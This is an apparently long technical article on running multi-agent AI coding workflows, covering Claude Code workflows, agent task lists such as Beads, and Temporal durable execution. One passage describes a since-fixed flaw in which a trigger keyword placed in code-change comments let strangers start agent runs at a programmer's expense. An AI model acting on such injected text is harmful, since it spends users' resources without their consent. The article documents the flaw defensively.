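Before a run starts, Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for permission. The programmer can accept, refuse, or read the script first. For the code review, the phases would be "List", "Review and check" and "Report". If Claude had also planned to fix the faults, the list would probably include an extra phase. The phase names don't show how many agents will start or which ones wait for others, so a programmer who wants to know has to read the script.

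How often Claude Code asks for approval to run a workflow depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, it asks before every run, unless the programmer has told it to stop asking about a particular saved workflow. In auto mode, it asks only before the first workflow, and a "yes" covers all later ones, while a classifier reviews the agents' actions in the programmer's place. When another program starts Claude Code with `claude -p`, it never asks, and the ordinary permission rules apply.

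After the programmer approves the script, its agents' commands still go through the usual permission checks. In auto mode, the classifier doesn't treat a prompt from the script as a request from the programmer. If Claude writes "post the confirmed faults as a public comment" into a prompt, that line doesn't give the agent the programmer's authority to post.

Anthropic has also tightened what can start a workflow. Until June 2026, according to Vonk, the trigger was the word "workflow", which people often typed without wanting a large group of agents. Anthropic replaced it with "ultracode". Before version 2.1.210, the new keyword also worked in code-change comments that other software passed into the conversation, so a stranger who could comment on a change could start a run at the programmer's expense. The keyword now works only in a prompt that a person types.

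Once a run has started, the programmer can't give it new instructions or answer its questions. It pauses by itself only when an agent needs permission for an action or hits a usage limit. For approval between stages, Anthropic recommends a separate workflow for each stage. In the code review example, the first workflow would return the report to the conversation, and the second would post it after the programmer had read and approved it. The first workflow has already ended by then, so approving the report doesn't cause the model to write another, which was the error in the LangGraph example. Claude still has to pass the approved text to the second workflow unchanged.

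Large projects often use several workflows. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used them to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One workflow worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The next wrote the Rust files, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers for each file. A loop then corrected errors until the build and the tests ran cleanly. The port produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, passed 99.8% of the existing tests and took eleven days from the first commit to the merge. Dividing a job this way means that a problem in the second workflow doesn't make the first one run again.

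### Which agents run again

According to the reference documentation, a resumed run in some cases repeats a lot of finished work. This is more exact than Anthropic's promise at launch that an interrupted job "picks up where it left off instead of starting over".

To resume a stopped run, programmers ask Claude to relaunch the same script. The runtime goes through the script from the top and compares each agent with the one that started at the same position in the previous run. If the earlier agent completed and had the same prompt, the runtime returns the saved answer without calling a model. The first agent that failed or whose prompt has changed runs again, and so does every agent that starts after it, including agents that completed the first time.

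Anthropic illustrates the rule with a script that starts agents A, B, C and D in that order. In the first case below, the programmer relaunches the same script after B fails. In the second, the programmer edits the script so that C starts before B.

| Start position | Previous run | Relaunch after B failed | Relaunch with C moved before B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, saved answer | A, saved answer |
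| 2 | B | B runs again | C runs again |
| 3 | C | C runs again | B runs again |
| 4 | D | D runs again | D runs again |

In the second case, no agent has failed and no prompt has changed. C's answer is still saved, but under position 3, and the runtime is looking for B at position 2.

The code review example shows how much work the rule can repeat. Suppose the script runs the three reviews in one parallel() call and stops with an error if any result is missing. Review B fails after A and C have finished. On relaunch, the runtime returns the saved file list and A's findings, then reruns B for 6 minutes and C for 10 minutes, side by side. It reruns C because C started after B. The two reruns use 16 minutes of agent time, although rerunning B alone would take 6. The report arrives 20 minutes after the relaunch. In LangGraph, pending writes would have kept C's findings, so the report would arrive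 after 16 minutes.

If the script had started C first and B last, the same failure would have lost only 6 minutes. The agents most likely to fail should therefore start last, if the programmer can identify them.

The pipeline version does worse because it continues without B. The checks for A and C finish, and the last agent writes a report that lists B as not reviewed. Completing the report requires only review B, check B and a new report, which take 11 minutes of agent time. But under the documented rule, a relaunch reuses only the file list and review A, which took 6 of the original 37 minutes, and repeats the other 31 minutes of work. Starting a separate workflow for file B alone would take less agent time.

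In larger runs, the first failure tends to come early relative to the number of agents. Suppose a script starts 500 agents, one per file, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing. About ten will fail, and the first failure comes after 49 successes on average. A relaunch therefore reuses about 49 answers and runs about 450 agents again, although only about ten failed. Some of those 450 will also fail. If the programmer keeps relaunching until no agent fails, the job takes about 3,000 agent runs, compared with about 510 if only the failed agents ran again.

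A script can avoid much of this by calling agent() again within the same run when the first call fails. But the failed attempt remains in the run's history. If the programmer later stops and relaunches the run, everything after the failed attempt runs again under a strict reading of the rule.

How the programmer deals with a stuck agent also affects how much work is repeated. Suppose reviewers A and C have finished by minute 13, but B seems stuck. Pressing "x" on B stops only that agent, but this counts as a failure, so a relaunch repeats both B and C. Stopping the whole run doesn't count as a failure for any agent, so a relaunch keeps C's answer and repeats only B. Pressing "r" on B is simpler still, because it restarts only B while the run continues.

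When a completed agent runs again, it also repeats its external effects. If reviewer C posted a comment before B failed, the relaunch posts a second one. Actions such as posting comments are safer in a separate workflow that starts after all the reviews and checks have succeeded.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the rule follows start order, but one advantage is that running C again removes a risk that remains in LangGraph, where C's findings could depend on a file edit from B's failed attempt. Claude Code's protection is incomplete because A ran alongside B and could have read the same edit, but Claude Code still keeps A's answer.

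Because Claude Code compares prompts, it runs the checks again if a developer makes the checkers' instructions stricter while a run is stopped. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework would continue with the old results. But Claude Code doesn't compare the files an agent reads, so if a colleague rewrote file A overnight, it would still return the old findings. A script could include a fingerprint of each file's contents in the agent's prompt, so that a changed file changes the prompt too.

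### Why the script cannot read the clock

Replay works only if the script makes the same agent() calls each time. If every prompt included the current time, no prompt would match on relaunch and every agent would run again. A script that picked five files at random for a second review would pick different ones on relaunch, so those calls would not match either. Claude Code therefore makes the script fail with an error if it calls Date.now() or Math.random(), or calls new Date() without a date. A programmer who needs a timestamp can pass it in through args, which holds the run's input and can stay the same on every relaunch.

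The script also can't read files, run commands or load libraries. Anthropic explains this differently, saying that the agents do the work and the script only coordinates them. But the restriction also helps with replay. A script that read the list of changed files from disk might get a different list after an interruption. In the example, an agent makes the list, and the runtime returns the saved one.

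Parallel agents can still finish in a different order each time. In the example, check A starts first only because review A ends before review B. On a relaunch the saved answers arrive at once, so the checks may not start in the same order as before. That probably explains a fault that Anthropic describes in versions before 2.1.305, where completed agents could run again even though nobody had edited the script. It affected scripts that ran more than one agent for each item in a pipeline() or each task in a parallel() call, as the code review script above does. Version 2.1.305 prevents these reruns, but only for runs that start after the update.

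### Stalled agents and missing answers

If an agent produces no output within a time limit, Claude Code restarts it, up to five times including any restarts the programmer requests. If the sixth attempt also stalls, the call fails. Tokens used in stalled attempts count towards the run's total.

Suppose checker A breaks a line of code to see whether a test fails, then stalls before repairing it. The agent making the second attempt finds the broken line with no record of who broke it, and may report it as the programmer's mistake. A workflow can give an agent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code, which at least keeps such edits away from the other agents. Checkers can also start by restoring their copy to a known version.

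The stall limit doesn't include time spent waiting for tools, so a long test suite won't make an agent look stalled. It also can't catch a test that never finishes, so the test command needs its own time limit. A programmer can raise the stall limit for an agent that works silently for long periods, but at 30 minutes per attempt, a model that never answers would hold up the run for three hours before the call failed.

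When an agent fails inside parallel() or pipeline(), the run continues with null in place of the missing answer. When the script waits directly for an agent, as it does for the file list, a failure ends the run with an error.

Scripts can easily hide a null. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation removes null entries before it returns its results, which keeps the program tidy, but readers can't tell that anything is missing. If the code review did the same after reviewer B failed, the report would cover only files A and C, and a programmer could easily conclude that file B had no faults. The script above marks such files as "not reviewed" instead. Similarly, Claude Code's built-in research workflow lists a claim as unverified when its checkers can't examine it.

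### Usage limits and the end of a session

Since version 2.1.271, a run can wait for a usage limit to reset, but only in an interactive session with a claude.ai subscription and automatic continuation turned on. The limit must also reset within 24 hours, so a weekly limit may not qualify, and a run can wait only twice. If any of these conditions isn't met, the affected agents fail. For example, if the code review runs every night through `claude -p` and reaches a usage limit, its agents fail and the report marks many files "not reviewed".

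A run can usually survive the end of a session if the programmer returns to the same one.

| What the programmer does | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Moves the session to the background | Claude Code replays the run there and continues it |
| Exits and later reopens the session with `claude --resume` | The run stops, and a relaunch can use its saved answers |
| Exits and starts a new session | The workflow starts over as a new run |
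| Reopens a cloud session after its virtual machine has gone | A relaunch can still use answers from completed agents |

The saved answers are on the programmer's computer in a folder that belongs to the session, so a new session can't use them. If Claude tries to relaunch a run and Claude Code can't find its answers, the relaunch fails with an error instead of quietly starting the whole job again and charging for everything a second time.

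A session also won't wait for a usage limit to reset once the programmer moves it to the background. If the programmer starts a long review, hits the limit, and moves the session to the background before going home, the agents may fail.

### The 70-bug test on Claude Managed Agents

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic added dynamic workflows in beta to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the main agent decides when to start a run, based on its standing instructions and the user's message. The plan doesn't need approval before the run starts. A developer can tell the agent in the prompt to describe its plan and wait for an answer, but the model may not follow that instruction.

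Workflows are on by default in the newest agent configuration, so an agent that a developer moves over from the older configuration can start launching them without the developer meaning it to. The service charges for every agent's tokens, plus $0.08 per hour of the session. Developers can set a spending limit only when they create the session.

To demonstrate the feature, Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines and compared a dynamic workflow with a single agent. The single agent found between 14 and 27 bugs per run (20% to 39%), while the workflow consistently found 66 (94%) (杨, 2026, *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*).

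杨 gives no token count for either side, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing up the work and how much from using more tokens. If each single-agent run found about 20 of the 70 bugs at random, independently of the other runs, eight or nine runs together would find about 66. Real runs would keep finding the same easy bugs, so it would probably take more than nine to reach 66, and they might never get there. A fairer comparison would run the single agent repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as the workflow, then merge its findings.

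The report also doesn't say how many false alarms there were. A workflow that lists 66 real bugs among 80 findings is far more useful than one that lists them among 800, because somebody has to check every finding. The test still suggests that a workflow covers a large codebase much more thoroughly than a single pass by one agent, which fits Anthropic's observation that Claude tends to stop partway through long tasks.

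### GitHub Copilot's dynamic workflows

On October 1, 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a feature with the same name for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a program that, as in Claude Code, starts agents in sequence or in parallel and passes structured results between them. Either the programmer or Copilot can write the program.

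Copilot's programs can stop at a checkpoint for the programmer to review the results, then resume. In some versions of Copilot, the programs can also ask the programmer for input. GitHub's example is a workflow that runs the checks before a software release, has an agent assess any failures, and pauses for a person to read the findings. In Claude Code, this job would need two workflows. A Copilot version of the code review could show the report, wait for approval and post the comment in a single run.

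Copilot's programs can also run commands and call other services directly, whereas a Claude Code script must have an agent do it. Posting a comment, for example, needs no judgement, so a line of code can do it without using tokens or rewording the text.

GitHub's announcement doesn't explain how Copilot saves finished steps, or whether a resumed program continues from the line where it paused or runs again from the top. If it runs again from the top, Copilot needs to save the results of commands and service calls as well as those of agents. Otherwise a program that posted a comment before the pause would post it again afterwards. Until teams know which way Copilot works, they should take the same precautions as with a pause in LangGraph.

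## Agent teams and Beads: a shared task list with dependencies

A LangGraph developer defines the workflow graph in advance, and a Claude Code workflow contains it in a script. A third approach stores the graph as a list of tasks that the agents read and change. Each task records its status and the tasks it depends on. An idle agent finds a task whose dependencies are all complete, claims it so that no other agent takes it, does the work and marks it complete.

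Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, call the tasks that agents can start at a given moment the frontier:

F = { v : status(v) = pending, and status(u) = done for every edge (u, v) }

A task v is on the frontier if no agent has taken it and every task u it depends on is done. The table shows the code review at minute 8, with four agents working.

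| Task | Waits for | Status | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Nothing | Completed | 1 |
| Review A | List files | Completed | 1 |
| Review B | List files | Completed | 2 |
| Review C | List files | In progress | 3 |
| Check A | Review A | In progress | 4 |
| Check B | Review B | Pending, ready | None |
| Check C | Review C | Pending, blocked | None |
| Report | All three checks | Pending, blocked | None |

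Only check B is on the frontier, so agent 1, idle since minute 6, claims it. Agent 1 or 2 takes check C when it opens at minute 12. The report is ready at minute 16, as in the fastest schedule, although nobody assigned the tasks in advance.

With three agents, the only task open to agent 1 at minute 6 is check A, which would have it judge its own findings. The task list doesn't prevent this. If the agents' instructions forbid it, check A waits for agent 2 until minute 8, and the report is ready at minute 18.

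The dependencies in such a list set the order of tasks but pass no data between them. LangGraph passes a reviewer's findings to the checker through the shared state, while here the reviewer has to put them in a file, a note or a message. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) tested plans that got the order right but left out some of these data dependencies, using two models on four coding tasks based on real GitHub issues. On the easiest task, later agents recovered because their instructions already contained what they needed. Broken data dependencies also led agents to read files too early, overwrite each other's work and occasionally fail. A repaired plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as doing the steps one after another.

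### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code offers a shared task list in agent teams, an experimental feature that programmers have to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a team has a lead (the programmer's main session), several teammates, a task list and a mailbox. Each teammate is a separate Claude session with its own context window. It starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. Unlike most subagents, teammates can message each other directly.

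A task is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that finishes one can claim the next unassigned, unblocked task. If teammates 1 and 2 both try to claim check B at once, Claude Code locks the file so that only one claim succeeds.

In Claude Code, ordinary software handles the lock. Cursor, which makes a code editor, first let its agents manage the lock on a shared file themselves. Some held it too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor later reported that more prompting did not help.

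Anthropic suggests three to five teammates with five or six tasks each, so the eight-task code review is small for a team. For work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or subagents. Teammates don't get separate working copies of the code, so each should work on different files. That is awkward for checkers that change code on purpose to test a finding.

Anthropic introduced tasks with dependencies partly because subagents needed something to share, and partly because reminders about a fixed to-do list made Claude stick to the list when it should have changed course. But since version 2.1.268, Anthropic has left the task tools out on models newer than Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 unless the programmer asks for them, except in background and cloud sessions. It says that newer models keep track of long work without a checklist and that the tools take up context. These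 are good reasons to leave the tools out for one agent working alone, but weaker ones for a team.

Teams on newer models therefore coordinate by message unless the programmer sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1`. Without the list, no software stops a teammate from starting the report before the checks are done. Exporting the variable in the shell isn't enough if teammates run in their own terminal panes, because Claude Code doesn't pass it on to them. The lead could then have a task list that its teammates can't use.

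When the programmer closes a session and later resumes it, the task list is still on disk, but teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal, the default, are gone. The lead may try to message them, in which case Anthropic advises telling it to start new ones.

If the session ends at minute 9 of the code review, the list shows three tasks completed and three in progress: review C and checks A and B. The other two are waiting for those three. A new teammate looks for unassigned tasks, so it would probably find nothing to do until the lead or the programmer reset the three abandoned ones. Anthropic doesn't describe a timeout that would reset them automatically.

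Reviewers' findings may also be lost. When a teammate finishes, Claude Code sends its final answer to the lead's conversation, where it stays. But messages between teammates pass through files in a folder that Claude Code deletes when the session ends, so reviewers should also write their findings to a file.

### Beads

Beads keeps the task list in a database outside any agent's session. The programmer Steve Yegge released it in October 2025. In *The Beads Revolution*, he describes going from an idea to a thousand GitHub stars in six days, with AI writing the code. According to the project's README from that month, Beads (2025), the name refers to the dependencies that chain tasks together like beads.

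Each task is called a bead or an issue, and agents manage it with a command-line program, `bd`:

```bash
bd create "Review file A"      # suppose its ID is bd-a1b2
bd create "Check file A"       # suppose its ID is bd-c3d4
bd dep add bd-c3d4 bd-a1b2     # the check waits for the review
bd ready --claim --json        # claim the first ready task
bd close bd-a1b2               # the review is done
```

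Beads computes each ID from the task's title, description, creator and creation time, so two agents that create tasks at the same time don't give them the same ID.

The database stores each dependency as its own record with a type. The type `blocks` means one task must close before another can start. With `parent-child`, a blocked parent also blocks its subtasks. The types `related` and `discovered-from` record a connection without affecting the order. When an agent runs `bd ready`, Beads returns the open tasks that have no open blockers and have not been deferred.

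Beads also rejects a dependency that would create a loop. If checker A rejects the findings for file A, it can't make the first review depend on the check. Instead, it has to create a second review and a second check, and make the report wait for the new check.

The database is Dolt, which keeps a history of changes much as Git does for code. By default it sits in the project's `.beads` folder and accepts one writer at a time. Beads' *Architecture Overview* recommends running Dolt as a server when several agents write at once. Copies on different machines exchange changes only when someone pushes and pulls them, so two agents on different laptops could claim the same review and not find out until the next exchange.

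A task can be closed before its code reaches the main branch, because the task list and the code are stored separately. Beads handles this with gates, special tasks that stay open until something outside the list happens, such as a merge, a finished test run or a person's approval. In the code review, posting the report could wait for a gate that the programmer closes the next morning, and no process has to keep running overnight. If the report is in a file, the next agent posts the same text that the programmer approved.

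### Adding a task during the run

At minute 5, reviewer B finds that the real fault is in a fourth file, D, which isn't on the list. B creates two tasks, a review of D and a check of D, and another agent can claim the review at once. If the review takes 4 minutes, the check takes 3, and enough agents are free, the check ends at minute 12 and the report is still ready at minute 16.

The natural link for B to add is `discovered-from`, which shows that the new review came out of the review of B. That link doesn't block anything, so the report could start before anyone has looked at D. B must also make the report wait for the new review, preferably before closing its own task, since closing a task can make others ready.

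### When an agent dies or forgets

If reviewer C dies at minute 9, its task stays in progress. Check C waits for that task, and the report waits for check C. Agents 1, 2 and 4 finish the other checks by minute 14 and then have nothing to do.

The usual remedy is a lease, a claim that expires unless the agent renews it. In Beads a lease lasts five minutes, and the agent renews it by running `bd heartbeat`. By default, `bd reclaim` reopens a task only after its lease has been expired for ten minutes, a grace period that protects agents that have only paused. Beads recommends having a supervisor run `bd reclaim` on a timer.

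Suppose reviewer C last renewed its lease at minute 8. The lease expires at minute 13, and `bd reclaim` can reopen the task at minute 23. A new agent then needs 10 minutes for the review, 2 for the check and 2 for the report, so the report is ready at minute 37. One agent doing all eight steps in a row would also take 37 minutes. With no grace period, the report would be ready at minute 27.

A shorter wait makes it more likely that two agents will do the same task. If checker A spends 20 minutes on a slow test suite without renewing its lease, Beads can give the task to agent 2 after 15 minutes. According to Beads' *bd heartbeat*, checker A's next renewal then fails, which signals that it should stop. By then it may already have posted a comment about the fault, and agent 2 may post another. An agent should therefore renew its lease just before any action with external effects, which makes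 duplicates less likely but still possible.

The model also has to remember to renew the lease. Marcus, another tool for coordinating agents, avoids this in its *Assignment Lease System* design by extending the lease whenever the agent calls a Marcus tool. An agent waiting on a long test makes no calls, so its lease can still expire.

An agent can also finish a task and forget to mark it done. Anthropic lists this as a known problem with agent teams and advises checking the work and correcting the status by hand. Claude Code can run a programmer's own check when a teammate is about to go idle, and keep the teammate working if the check fails. That check could look for tasks the teammate left in progress. In Beads, the agent presumably stops renewing the lease when it moves on, so the task reopens and an agent does it again. This repeats finished work, but the report isn't blocked forever.

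The new agent starts with whatever the old one wrote down. Gas City's *Recover Agent Work After a Crash*, a guide from the site that hosts the Beads documentation, describes an agent whose session dies 25 minutes after it claimed a task. The database still holds the task's status, its acceptance criteria, a note about an implementation decision and a bug the agent found. The conversation and any unsaved output are lost, but uncommitted edits may survive on disk. If reviewer C had recorded each fault as it found it, its replacement could start from those notes.

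*A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026) measured how much work a timeout can save, though its workers were data-labelling processes, not agents holding conversations. The test killed two of four workers partway through 2,000 jobs. With fixed assignments and no timeout, 953 jobs never finished. When the system used a timeout to reopen abandoned jobs for the remaining workers, all 2,000 finished. Repeating a label is harmless, so this test doesn't show what can go wrong when a job is done twice.

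### Measured results

There seem to be no controlled measurements of Beads or of Claude Code's agent teams. *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes using Beads to divide up the work in a hackathon, but a single case can't show how much the task list contributed.

The closest test is of LATTE, which Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues built. A lead agent and four workers share an editable graph. Workers can add tasks and claim any that are ready, but only the lead can reopen a stalled task or force one to close. The experiment ran 300 trials on data analysis, debugging and extending a code library, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Token and time figures are for successful trials.

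| Team design | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Equal agents, no lead | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Lead assigns all tasks | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Task graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT (fixed job roles) | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

The reduction in token use is the clearest result. LATTE's lead over the equal agents in accuracy and time was not statistically significant. On the library task, where the instructions named every function in advance, the fixed graph and LATTE both reached 40% accuracy, so the ability to add tasks seems to matter most when the work is uncertain. All five designs were teams, so the table can't show whether one agent would have done as well.

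LATTE's software flags workers that have gone quiet, and the lead decides whether to reopen their tasks. Leads reopened tasks in 36% of trials, though some of those workers may have been slow rather than crashed. The slowest 5% of tasks took at least 130 seconds with LATTE, compared with 294 seconds in teams with a fixed graph.

An earlier experiment found that letting agents choose their own tasks made teams slower and increased test failures. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty programming tasks. The median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the experimenters assigned the tasks beforehand, but only 0.88 times as fast when agents claimed tasks themselves. With self-claiming, median test failures rose from 4 to 19, though the wait for the slowest agent fell from 2.64 seconds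 to 1.42.

The agents in that experiment overwrote each other's files and started tasks whose dependencies weren't finished. LATTE's software decides which agent gets a task when more than one claims it, and it offers only tasks whose dependencies are complete. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

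## A purchasing agent on a durable execution engine

Many business tasks last weeks and consist mostly of waiting, whereas a code review lasts minutes and somebody is usually there to restart it. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) describes Stock Replenisher, an agent that buys parts for a manufacturer. When the stock of a part falls below a reserve level, the agent gets quotes from suppliers and chooses one. It waits two days for the procurement manager to approve the price, places a purchase order, and waits three weeks for the goods.

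The agent's process will probably restart at least once over those 23 days, if only for a software update. Calls to suppliers may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never. Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers have often dealt with such problems by writing their own retries, timeouts and checkpoints, which tend to be brittle.

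A durable execution engine takes over this work. It records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, it reruns the program, skips the steps it has already recorded and rebuilds the program's state from the record. Examples include Temporal, Restate, DBOS and Resonate.

### Workflow code and activities

Temporal divides a program into two kinds of code. Workflow code decides what happens next. Activities are functions that do the work, such as requesting a quote, calling a model or sending an order. Processes called workers run both, while a separate server, the Temporal Service, keeps the record and hands out work. A simplified Stock Replenisher could look like this, leaving out the activities and the data types:

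```python
def step(activity, *args):
    return workflow.execute_activity(
        activity, args=args, start_to_close_timeout=timedelta(minutes=5))

@workflow.defn
class Replenish:
    def __init__(self):
        self.request_id = None
        self.decision = None
        self.delivered = False

    @workflow.signal
    async def decide(self, decision):
        if decision.request_id == self.request_id:
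            self.decision = decision

    @workflow.signal
    async def goods_arrived(self):
        self.delivered = True

    @workflow.run
    async def run(self, part, quantity):
        quotes = await step(get_quotes, part, quantity)
        choice = await step(ask_model_to_choose, quotes)
        self.request_id = str(workflow.uuid4())
        await step(ask_manager, choice, self.request_id)
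        await workflow.wait_condition(lambda: self.decision is not None)
        if not self.decision.approved:
            return "refused"
        key = f"{workflow.info().workflow_id}/order"
        order = await step(place_order, choice, key)
        await workflow.wait_condition(lambda: self.delivered)
        return order
```

`step()` runs an activity and allows five minutes for each attempt. In Prakash's agent, the model picks every action in a loop. Here the code fixes the order of the steps, which makes a restart easier to follow, and the model chooses only the supplier.

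When the workflow code calls an activity, the worker sends the Temporal Service a command to schedule it. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, the service then saves events showing that the activity was scheduled, started and completed. The completion event contains the result. Ordinary calculations, such as comparing two prices, produce no commands or events. The saved events form the run's Event History, which Temporal keeps in a database so that it survives a crash of the service.

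### A crash after the quotes arrive

Suppose three quotes arrive on Monday morning, and the worker crashes before the workflow code calls the model to choose one. The Event History already contains the part and quantity the run started with and the completed get_quotes activity with its three quotes.

The worker doesn't report back within 10 seconds, the default limit, so the Temporal Service records a timeout and schedules the work again. Another worker fetches the history and runs run() from its first line with the original part and quantity. At get_quotes, the worker creates the same command as before, but checks it against the history instead of sending it. It finds the completed activity and takes the quotes from there, so the suppliers don't receive a second request. The history has no event for the next line, so the worker sends that command and the model makes its choice.

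The same thing happens if someone restarts the workers ten days into the wait for delivery, except that the history is longer.

| Step | Crash after the quotes arrive | Restart ten days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Get quotes | Result comes from the history | Result comes from the history |
| Model chooses a supplier | Runs for the first time | Result comes from the history |
| Ask the manager | Runs for the first time | Result comes from the history |
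| Manager's approval | Still to come | Comes from the history |
| Place the order | Runs for the first time | Result comes from the history |
| Wait for the goods | Still to come | Continues |

A crash during the model call takes longer to notice. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the service can't tell when a worker has crashed, so it relies on the activity's time limit. In this example, Temporal waits five minutes and then runs the activity again. If a long activity sends regular heartbeats, Temporal retries it soon after they stop.

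The model may choose a different supplier on the second attempt, but this does no harm because nobody has acted on the first answer and the history will contain only one answer. Once Temporal has recorded the choice, every later replay returns it, so the manager's approval on Wednesday applies to the supplier and price that the model chose on Monday. A LangGraph node that called the model and then interrupt() would have called the model again when it resumed.

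### Why the code must repeat its decisions

Like a Claude Code workflow script, Temporal's workflow code must be deterministic, meaning that the same input and the same recorded results always lead to the same commands in the same order. In Temporal's walkthrough, a workflow breaks this rule by drawing a random number and sleeping for four hours if the number is at least 50. In the first run it draws 84, so the history records a timer. During replay it draws 14, skips the timer and goes straight to the next activity. Replay can't continue because the worker finds a timer in the history where the code now requests an activity.

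The purchasing agent's workflow code could easily make the same mistake by reading the computer's clock to check whether a quote is still valid. Suppose the quote has an hour left on Wednesday, so the code places the order. When the worker restarts on Friday, the code finds that the quote has expired and tries to request new ones, although the history shows an order. Temporal raises an error and keeps retrying until a developer corrects the code. The order still exists, but the run can't react to the supplier's messages or the arrival of the goods until then.

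An engine that didn't check the order of commands could cause a worse error. Vanlightly (2025) gives the example of a program that lets customers pay with loyalty points and charges their card if they don't have enough. A customer pays with points, and then the program fails while sending the receipt. When it runs again, it looks up the customer's points, finds too few because the first run spent them, and charges the card as well. Making the lookup a recorded step prevents this, because the second run then uses the same balance as the first.

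Temporal provides replay-safe versions of the clock, random numbers and unique identifiers, so the code above calls workflow.uuid4(). When a replay doesn't match the saved history, Claude Code reruns the changed agent and all later ones, while Temporal stops. Stopping seems better for purchases, because rerunning the later steps could place a second order.

Model calls fit into this scheme as activities. The model's answers can vary from call to call, because the workflow code uses only the recorded answer. This also works for a loop like Prakash's, where the model decides what to do next. If the agent has made 40 model calls when its worker crashes, the new worker repeats those 40 steps in the same order with the saved answers and calls the model only for the 41st. Replay also preserves bad answers, so if the model misread a quote on Monday, restarting the worker won't make the model read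 it again.

### Waiting without a running process

No process needs to wait while the manager decides, whether that takes five seconds or five months. Phillip explains in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* that when workflow code reaches wait_condition(), the worker returns the task to the server and becomes free for other work. The run then exists only as saved state. When the manager clicks "approve", the company's approval page sends a signal, which is a message addressed to this run. The Temporal Service records the signal and schedules the run again. Any available worker replays the history, which now includes the approval, and continues to the order.

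Timers also keep counting when no process is running. According to Temporal's *Timers*, a workflow can sleep for months, and if the service is down when the timer is due, the code continues once the service is back. Restate gives the example of a service that should sleep for 12 hours but fails after 8. After the restart it sleeps only 4 more hours, whereas an ordinary sleep() would start over.

The sketch above has no deadline, so the run would stay open forever if the manager never answered. A developer can give wait_condition() a time limit and decide what happens when it expires. In Phillip's sample system, reminders go out every 24 hours, up to three times, and the request moves to a backup approver when the deadline passes. For Stock Replenisher, the code could remind the manager after one day and ask a deputy after three.

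The supplier can send a signal in the same way when the goods ship or the price changes. Many suppliers probably can't, and for their orders the agent has to check the status at intervals, using a timer and an activity.

### Placing one order instead of two

On Wednesday at 9:00 the manager approves, and a worker sends the order for 10,000 bolts. The supplier accepts it. The worker crashes before reporting this to Temporal, so the history shows that the activity started but not that it finished. At 9:05 the time limit expires, and Temporal runs place_order again.

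Temporal guarantees that the workflow code will see the activity complete exactly once, if its retry settings allow enough attempts, but the activity itself may run more than once. To prevent duplicate orders, the worker usually sends a unique label, called an idempotency key, with the order. The supplier records each key and ignores later requests with the same key.

| Time | Without a key | With a key |
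|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Supplier books 10,000 bolts | Supplier books 10,000 bolts and saves the key |
| 9:00 | Worker crashes before reporting | Worker crashes before reporting |
| 9:05 | Temporal runs the activity again | Temporal runs the activity again with the same key |
| 9:05 | Supplier books another 10,000 bolts | Supplier recognises the key and returns the first order's number |

The supplier has to catch the duplicate order, because neither Temporal nor the agent can detect it. If the supplier ignores the key, it will book both orders. It must also keep its list of keys for at least as long as a retry might arrive.

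This works only if every attempt sends the same key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that most teams go wrong here by generating a new identifier when they retry. The key in the sketch comes from the workflow ID, a name that the developer gives to the run. Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id* recommends using a business identifier, such as an order number, as the workflow ID.

Temporal's advice on keys is not quite consistent. *Activity Definition* suggests combining the activity's ID with the run ID, which Temporal assigns, while Phillip suggests the workflow ID plus the name of the step. The difference matters when a developer resets a run, sending it back to an earlier point in its history, because the reset run gets a new run ID.

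| Key made from | Retry after a crash | Reset to a point before the order | Next month's order for the same part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random ID made inside place_order | Second order | Second order | Goes through |
| Run ID and activity ID | One order | Second order | Goes through |
| Workflow ID and step name, with a new workflow ID for each shortage | One order | One order | Goes through |
| Part number alone | One order | One order | Supplier ignores it as a duplicate |

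Phillip's version is safer here, provided that every shortage gets its own workflow ID. However, if the developer resets the run because the quantity was wrong, the supplier will treat the corrected order as a duplicate of the old one. Someone then has to cancel the first order and send the corrected one with a new key.

AWS suggests another way to make a key, by hashing the workflow ID, the task type and the request's contents. This works in the sketch because Temporal recorded the model's choice before the order went out, so both attempts send the same contents. If the model wrote the request again after a restore, the hash would change and the key would no longer identify the retry as a duplicate.

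Some suppliers don't accept a key. In that case, the developer can use a mode in AWS's durable execution software that saves a record before an activity starts. If a crash interrupts the activity, the program receives an error on replay instead of running the activity again. A retry policy can still restart it, so the developer also has to turn retries off. The agent then never orders twice, but it may not order at all, so someone has to check whether the interrupted order went through.

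### When no reply arrives

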